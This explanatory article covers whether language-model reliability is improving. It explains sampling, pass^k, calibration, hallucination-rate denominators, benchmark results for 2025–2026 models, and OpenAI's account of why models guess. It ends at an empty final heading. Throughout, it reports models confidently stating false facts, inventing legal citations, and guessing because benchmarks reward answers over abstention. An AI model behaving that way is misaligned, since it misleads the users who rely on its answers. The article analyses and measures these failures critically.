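# Does reliability in language models improve toward human-level performance, and how should progress be judged?

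## What do "reliable" and "human-level" mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which use tools to browse the web, write code or change records over many steps. These systems make mistakes, such as stating false things as fact or failing at tasks they have done correctly before. It is hard to tell whether these mistakes are becoming rarer and how they compare with people's mistakes, partly because "reliable" and "human-level" each have several meanings.

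Two events of November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He produced it with Anthropic's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two organisations of Lean specialists certified the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that the hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI assistance after September.

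*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by a group at Google four days after Alpöge's announcement, tested models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Under a stricter rule, which required success on repeated attempts and on close variants of the same question, the same five averaged 85.8%. The group kept a seed question only if at least one model on a panel of five had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures probably overstate how often models fail at simple questions in general. Even so, they show that the same generation of models that does research mathematics still fails some elementary questions.

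### How a model produces an answer

For each position in the text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.04. Most runs will give the correct answer, but about one in twenty-five will give Sydney. In a long answer, an unlucky draw can also cause later errors, because every later prediction depends on the text so far.

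A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. A low temperature concentrates the probability on one or a few tokens and a high one spreads it out, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains; some randomness makes the text more varied and more like human language. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. When two tokens are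 nearly tied, the number of other requests on the server can therefore change which one is chosen.

The effect of numerical noise depends on the task. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that noise matters least where a model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and that short answers have fewer tokens for it to affect. This fits a result in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), where leading models answered 20 short factual questions extremely consistently, whether the questions were asked neutrally, with a promise of reward, or with a threat of punishment.

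Removing randomness does not make models reliable on long tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three small agents at temperature zero with the batch effect switched off. Two agents became more consistent and one became less so, and all three were still less likely to succeed three times in a row than on a single attempt. Even a fully deterministic model would repeat its wrong answers, and it could still answer a reworded question differently.

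### Accuracy, errors and confidence

Accuracy is the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right, averaged over attempts. Otherwise, the model either makes an error by giving a wrong answer or abstains by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when researchers asked for the title of one computer scientist's doctoral dissertation. An agent that clicks the wrong button makes an error but doesn't hallucinate, because it asserts nothing. On a test of factual questions, though, OpenAI treats the error rate as the hallucination rate.

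Other tests divide the same number of wrong answers by a different total. The last two rows below are calculated from OpenAI's published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |
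| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy than the newer one, but it makes almost three times as many false statements. The newer model's hallucination rate is 26%, 54% or 33% depending on the denominator, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given.

Errors are easier for a user to manage if the model indicates which answers are doubtful. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is well calibrated; if 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration by grouping tasks by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging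 the gaps, with more weight on larger groups. A model that gave 70% confidence to every answer and got 70% right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the user find the wrong answers. The paper therefore separately measures discrimination, which is whether successes receive higher confidence than failures.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because the same prompt can give different results, researchers run each task several times and report two further measures. Let p be the chance that a model succeeds at a particular task on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. Then:

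- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on tasks where the model always succeeds or always fails. Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 9 runs out of 10. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 runs, and 126 of them include no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power would give 59%, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

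They also stress that testers must compute the measures for each task before averaging, because an average success rate hides how success is spread over the tasks. For example, a model that always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same expected success rate as one that solves every task with probability 0.9.

| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
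| Model B | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

Someone who wants to hand over routine work would prefer A, because a trial period would reveal which tasks it cannot do. A person could take those back, and the rest would need no checking. B has a one-in-ten chance of failing even a task it has done well before, so a person must check everything.

The preference reverses when results are easy to check. If a computer can recognise a correct result, B will solve almost any problem within a few attempts, while A will still fail the same tenth of problems. Even without a checker, the majority answer from five runs of B would be right 99.1% of the time if its errors were independent. Easy checking partly explains the events of November, because a mathematician with Lean can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes. The stricter rule in *Humanity's First Exam* counts every failure.

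Real systems lie between A and B. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report on an agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, which attempted each of a set of everyday computer tasks ten times. It solved about 78% of them at least once and about 36% all ten times. That leaves about 22% that it never solved and about 42% that it solved only some of the time.

A rising average can also hide losses. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model before and after further training on 104 banking-support tasks. Its mean success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its measured rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops will be due to chance, but a customer who relied daily on a task with a real drop would have found the upgraded model worse.

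Engineers mean more by reliability than repeated success. Rabanser and colleagues looked at practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture and arrived at four properties:

- **Consistency:** the system behaves the same way when it runs again under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** it copes with small changes, such as a user who writes "end my plan" where another would write "cancel my subscription".
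- **Predictability:** its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** its failures do limited harm. A badly formatted table and a deleted database are both failures, and accuracy counts them alike.

Their score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)^2, averaged over tasks, which gives model A a score of 1 and model B 0.64. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, because they deliberately measure reliability separately from capability. Pass^k depends on both correctness and consistency, so the two scores can move in different directions.

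Engineers measure very dependable systems in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In *New Paper*, a plain-language summary, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need three to five nines of accuracy before the pattern of the remaining failures stopped mattering.

### Which humans, and on how many tasks

"Human-level" can mean at least four things, depending on whether a model is compared with the typical person, a trained professional, the best expert, or a team that checks its own work. Suppose a model spots a faulty clause in a contract 95% of the time, while typical adults succeed 60% of the time, practising lawyers 93% and the best specialist 99%. The model is then far better than most people and slightly better than the ordinary lawyer, but it makes five times as many mistakes as the best specialist.

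A careful law firm, however, has a second lawyer read the contract. If each misses 7% of faults, and they miss them independently, both will miss only about 0.5%, a tenth of the model's rate. Two readers may well stumble over the same confusing sentence, so the true gain is probably smaller. Still, checking is how some institutions reach failure rates that no individual could. US aviation regulators aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and that is a standard for a whole system, which nobody would expect a pilot to meet alone. (A model can sit inside a checking procedure too, and then the fair comparison is between the two procedures.)

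The best-known formal scale, by Morris and colleagues (2023), uses percentiles. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it, a system is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, even the 50th percentile is a higher bar than the typical person's performance. Percentiles rank performance but don't measure how often people fail. On a task where skilled adults are right half the time, an "expert" system might still be wrong on a third of its attempts.

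The scale also separates performance from generality, the range of tasks over which a system performs at that level. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, ranks near the top for performance but can only play Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists it as "virtuoso", the 99th-percentile level, and *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists it as superhuman. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually require breadth as well as skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". The Riemann proof does not settle whether models have such breadth. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and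 coding, so models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The same score can be above or below "human-level", depending on which humans the model is compared with. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, specialists score around 90% in their own fields, and the best model had reached 48.4% by February 2026, as Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported. The model was well behind specialists in their own fields but very likely ahead of any one person who sat the whole exam, since nobody is an expert in all the subjects.

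The software around a model can also change its score. With a special adapter, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. With the benchmark's standard software, it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### What is in dispute

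Researchers disagree about what is improving. Accuracy has clearly risen. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases, whereas Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam's elementary questions within six months. The two sources measured different things on different tasks.

People also disagree about whether a model's errors can be soundly compared with a person's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that models hallucinate less than people do. Testing this claim requires choosing the people and the questions, and deciding whether the people may look things up or decline to answer.

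The remaining dispute is over whether the trend will last. Rabanser and colleagues do not expect it to stay linear, though a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They expect each additional nine to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. If so, going from 99% to 99.999% would take roughly three times that effort.

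## Are language models making fewer false statements?

Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave fewer false answers to factual recall questions in 2026 than their predecessors had in late 2025. They recalled more facts, and some declined to answer much more often. Other tests show less progress. In long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, one of the best models of early 2026 still made unfounded claims in more than 30% of cases with web search on. Models from 2026 did no better than one from 2025 on a set of hard questions about simulated worlds.

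### The rise in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their system card, a technical report that OpenAI publishes with each release, gave their results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures. The older model o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

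But o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% against 47%. On those figures, o1 left roughly 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more true and more false ones. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, saying that smaller models have less world knowledge.

The next generation regained some of the lost reliability. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many false answers as o4-mini, entirely because it abstained more. Tests by an outside company show that not all of OpenAI's later models followed this pattern.

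### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched a test of factual recall. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. A language-model agent drafts the questions from authoritative publications, then rewrites or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had many possible answers, so the agent rewrote it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

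The company wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and it tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard. Scores on the test therefore overstate how often a model is wrong about what people ordinarily ask.

Each model answers from memory, without web access or documents. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A second language model grades the answer. For example, one question asks for the heat content of a type of coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

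Let c, p, i and a be the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly, partially correctly, incorrectly and not at all. The company reports three figures:

- accuracy = c
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i), which runs from −100 to 100

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so it is by itself a poor guide to how many false statements a user will meet. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false. The model answered about 54% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 91% of the other 46%, or about 42% of all the questions.

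Because p + i + a equals 1 − c, anyone can convert the rate into the share of all questions that receive a false answer:

false answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model can therefore give fewer false answers by knowing more, which shrinks the second factor, or by abstaining more often when it doesn't know, which shrinks the first.

A very low hallucination rate does not show that a model is good. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the test was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that declined nearly every question it could not answer. Refusals earn less credit under the net score, but a model that refused every question would still have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models in the launch paper. Those models were told to abstain when unsure, but the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

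### Knowing more and abstaining more

The hallucination rate can mislead because it counts false answers only as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model with a higher rate can therefore give fewer false answers overall if it answers more questions correctly, as two models from 2025 show. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 answered 39 correctly and gave false answers to 81% of the other 61, or about 49 questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54 correctly and gave false answers to 88% of the other 46, or about 40 questions.

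The next table applies the same arithmetic to six models tested on the original 6,000 questions. The last column, and the rates for the two Claude models and GPT-5.5, are calculated from the models' published accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Score published | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (of questions not answered correctly) | False answers (of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
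| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb–Apr 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | Sept 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model writes to itself before answering.

Each company's later model gave fewer false answers than its earlier one. When the test launched, all but three tested models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. The best score rose to 13 within days, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It was 33 by April 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised it to 44.

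The companies reduced false answers in different ways. Anthropic's improvement from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1 came from greater knowledge. Accuracy almost doubled, and false answers fell by about a quarter even though the newer model was much more likely to guess.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer false answers than Gemini 3 Pro because it abstained more often. Its hallucination rate dropped by 38 points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, while its accuracy hardly changed. A model that refused questions at random would also give fewer false answers, but it would lose correct answers in proportion. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld about 18 false answers per 100 questions and lost almost no correct ones, so it must have had some usable indication of which answers were likely to be wrong.

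OpenAI's models improved later and more suddenly. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test in April 2026, but it answered wrongly more often than its peers and admitted ignorance less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%. The next model's rate was 51%, and its accuracy was 4 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

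Most of the improvement came from abstaining more often, by a rough calculation. The 4-point gain in accuracy removed at most 4 false answers per 100 questions. No model on the test exceeded 67% accuracy at the time, so GPT-6 Astra must have missed or declined at least 33 questions in 100. Cutting the share of those answered falsely by 41 points removed at least 13 false answers.

Abstention is probably easier to change than knowledge, because it depends on how a company trains a model to behave when unsure. Knowledge depends heavily on the model's size. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on rare facts from little-read web pages. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model recalled no correct answer or added a false one on 81% of questions, compared with 8.5% for the largest.

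A small model that abstains well can match a large one's rate of false answers but still give far fewer correct ones. On AA-Omniscience, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave about 22 false answers per 100 questions, but Haiku gave only 16 correct answers, compared with Gemini's 55.

### The figures for late 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the grading model. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. It also compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the progress.

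At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The company's October article on Carbon gave a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its November article on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. Each rate is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

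GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is worse than the 51% GPT-6 Astra scored two months earlier. The question set changed in between. However, Claude Fable 5.1 was scored on both versions, and its result fell only slightly, from about 73% to about 69%. The newer OpenAI model may well guess somewhat more than its predecessor, but two scores on different question sets cannot establish this.

Published hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon conflict. Artificial Analysis listed 11% for Carbon at high effort, but *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), an article on the site Auton AI News, reports 4.2% on version 1.1 after an update on 7 November and gives no effort setting. The article may have confused Carbon with Argon, which Artificial Analysis listed at 4%. It may instead have counted false answers as a share of all questions, which would be between 4% and 5% given Carbon's net score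 of 54 and its rate of 11%. A real revision is also possible, but 11% is the safer figure to use.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) adds to the confusion with a headline calling Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the best net score, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate. Argon's rate was so low that it must have answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly to finish outside the top three on net score.

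The published scores allow a fuller comparison of three of the leading models. The accuracy of Carbon and Opus 5.5, and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1, can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Version 1.1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (of questions not answered correctly) | False answers (of all questions) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
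| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum) | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 46 |

Which of these is best depends on how much harm a false answer does. The net score assumes that one false answer does as much harm as one correct answer does good. If a false answer instead does w times as much harm, the score per 100 questions is 68 − 22w for Fable 5.1 and about 59 − 5w for Carbon. Fable 5.1 scores higher when w is below about 0.5, and Carbon scores higher when w is above that. Someone who checks every answer quickly and loses little when one is wrong would therefore do better with Fable 5.1. A pharmacist looking up a dose would do better with Carbon, but would still want to check the answer.

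### Tests that show less progress

The same model can have very different error rates on two tests of factual recall. GPT-5.5 gave false answers to about 37% of the questions on AA-Omniscience. On the test by Pan and colleagues, which also allows no web access, it failed on only 2.7%. The difference comes mostly from how the testers chose the questions. Artificial Analysis favored questions that are hard for leading models. Pan and colleagues looked for facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and counted neither answer as a failure.

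The study focused less on outright failure than on whether a response gave both of the two best-documented accounts. Only responses that gave both counted as complete, and the best of the 32 models managed this on 52% of the questions. GPT-5.5 did so on 50% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 45%. On nearly all the rest, the models gave only one account. Such an answer contains no false statement and would pass an ordinary factual test, but it leaves the reader believing that the matter is settled.

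Other false statements don't come from missing knowledge. *HalluWorld* (2026) measures errors about simulated worlds whose true state the testers know, including grids described to the model in text. On the 12 hardest combinations of grid and text format, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%. GPT-5.5, released a year later, averaged 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8%.

Those gaps are too small to show that o3 is better, and the subset contains only cases that were difficult for at least five models. Still, a year of development brought no visible gain on the subset, and o3 had doubled o1's rate of false answers on PersonQA. A model that tends to guess about people it has little information about will not necessarily tend to misread a description it is given.

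Gains in abstention may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose hallucination rate had just dropped by 38 points, verified only about a quarter of the statements in its first trials on The Decoder's fact-checking test. That was fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The trials were informal, and The Decoder published few details.

The number of known false statements outside the laboratory has grown. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This count is poor evidence of how often a given model errs, because more lawyers were using the tools and judges had learned to look for the problem. But it shows why a falling error rate may bring little relief to the people who deal with the errors. If a model's error rate halves while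 its use grows tenfold, courts will see five times as many errors.

### What web search changes

Most of the tests above forbid the model to look anything up, but many chatbots can now search the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters when a model can search, because the model needs some knowledge of a subject to write a good query and must recognise a gap in its knowledge before it will search at all. On this view, a model should start searching at the point where a cautious model would say "I don't know".

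*HalluHard* (2026) measures how much search helps. Its authors wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and continued each one as a conversation of several turns. They did so because real conversations accumulate references, and an early mistake can be carried into later answers. They then checked the claims that the model made. A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed in either of two ways:

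- **Reference failure:** the source that the model cited does not exist or is not the one described.
- **Content failure:** the source exists but does not support the claim.

Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by about half, from about 60% of cases to just over 30%. That is a larger effect than most new model releases have had on AA-Omniscience. But search was far better at removing invented references than at removing unsupported content.

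The difference makes sense given how search works. A model that has just retrieved a list of real pages can copy a title and address from it instead of making them up. To get the content right, the model also has to find a relevant page, read it correctly, and claim no more than the page supports.

Language models make reading errors even when they don't have to search for information. Vectara, a company that sells search software, keeps a leaderboard on which models summarise a document they have been given. According to Voss, in July 2026 GPT-5.4 added unsupported material in 7% of summaries, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 3.3%. These rates are much lower than those on *HalluHard*, but the conditions are about the easiest a model could have.

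Readers could easily catch an invented reference because a search for the source would find nothing. A real source that does not support the claim takes longer to catch, since the reader has to open it and find the relevant passage. Voss also cites a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage, in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms got their citations wrong more often than their answers. On such platforms, a link would be very weak evidence that the answer was true.

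The *HalluHard* figures date from February 2026, and Anthropic has since released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Those models may do better, particularly if they abstain more. The gains on AA-Omniscience are only weak evidence that they do, because each question on that test has a single short answer, which a model can easily decline to give. In a long answer about a medical guideline, a model has to choose which claims to leave out, sentence by sentence. *HalluHard* also found that the hallucination rate varied with model size, the amount of reasoning, the subject and the position of the turn in the conversation, so a single percentage for "Claude with search" would be misleading even for one model.

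## Why do models still guess, and can false statements be eliminated?

Language models guess partly because they learn to imitate text, which leads them to produce plausible answers to questions whose answers they never learned. Most tests also encourage guessing, because they give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know". In principle, a system can still avoid false statements by declining to answer, although it then answers fewer questions. The proofs that hallucination is inevitable don't rule out this approach.

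The best-known account of these two causes is a September 2025 paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. It covers the two stages of training in turn. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text and becomes a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into a usable assistant, for example by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

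### Why imitation produces errors

The paper first shows that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, consist of |V| valid statements and |E| errors. A classifier has to tell the two apart in a mixture that is half valid statements, sampled from the training text, and half errors, chosen at random.

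A base model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count it as accepting a statement if the probability is above 1/|E| and as rejecting it otherwise. Either kind of mistake in sorting then leads to errors in what the model writes:

- **Accepting errors:** Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of the model's output.
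- **Rejecting valid statements:** Suppose the model rejects statements that make up 30% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, the statements it rejects also make up 30% of its output. Valid ones can account for very little of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must be errors.

Adding the two gives a lower bound on the error rate, the share of the base model's output that is false:

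error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the share of accepted statements in the model's output and their share in the training text. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the mixture. Rejecting 30% of the valid statements therefore misclassifies 15% of the mixture, which implies an error rate of about 30%.

The bound is informative only if the last two terms are small. |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave the accepted statements too little probability overall, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains errors that models can copy, so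 real error rates may be higher. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time.

Here, "calibrated" describes how often a model writes certain statements compared with how often they occur in its training text, not the confidence it states. A chatbot that answers every obscure question with "I don't know" writes those words far more often than they appear in its training text. It is therefore badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and the bound does not apply to it, even if its stated confidence always matches how often it is right.

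How well a model can classify depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. OpenAI's blog post on the paper compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled photos, a system can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photo, however many it sees. Other errors come from a weakness in the model and disappear when the model improves. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes the word in chunks and not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

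### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, the paper estimates the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%.

Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of any further statements will concern people who were not in the sample. A base model has no information about those people's birthdays, so any date it names has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

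With probability at least 99%, the error rate on N training examples satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, the second and third terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%. The base model must therefore give a false date at least 18% of the time, minus δ, if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact. It is useless for small collections because the third term is too large (90% with 10,000 examples).

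This result refines an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which didn't cover questions or the answer "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala pointed out that their argument doesn't explain why a model would invent books and articles, since most publications appear many times in a large training set. It also doesn't predict mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. The fabricated references that have embarrassed lawyers therefore need another explanation. One possibility is that a model of limited size can't store every title in its training data.

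### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the obituary birthdays, but OpenAI argues that common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave some. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores on such tests will tend to keep the one that guesses.

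The paper's remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k. Setting k = t/(1 − t) makes this positive exactly when p is greater than t:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0  
p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t  
p > t

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper's text mistakenly gives 2). At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

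The rule changes which model scores higher. The table applies it to the SimpleQA results of o4-mini, which almost always answered, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52% of questions.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |
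| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores higher only when wrong answers carry little or no penalty; the newer one scores higher at any threshold above about 4%. But a model that refused every question would score 0 and beat both at thresholds of 50% and above. Neither model was told of such a penalty when tested, and both might have abstained more if they had been. Still, even the newer, more cautious model was wrong more often than right when it answered, so it was guessing often.

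Artificial Analysis already uses the 50% version of this rule, since its net score subtracts one point for each false answer. OpenAI wants to go further by having testers state the threshold in each question of the main benchmarks, including programming tests, instead of adding separate hallucination tests. Stating the threshold means a single model can adapt to all users by answering only when its confidence is high enough, whereas with a hidden threshold, a cautious model can be best for some users and a bold one for others. India's engineering entrance exam also deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to.

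### Does rewarding abstention work?

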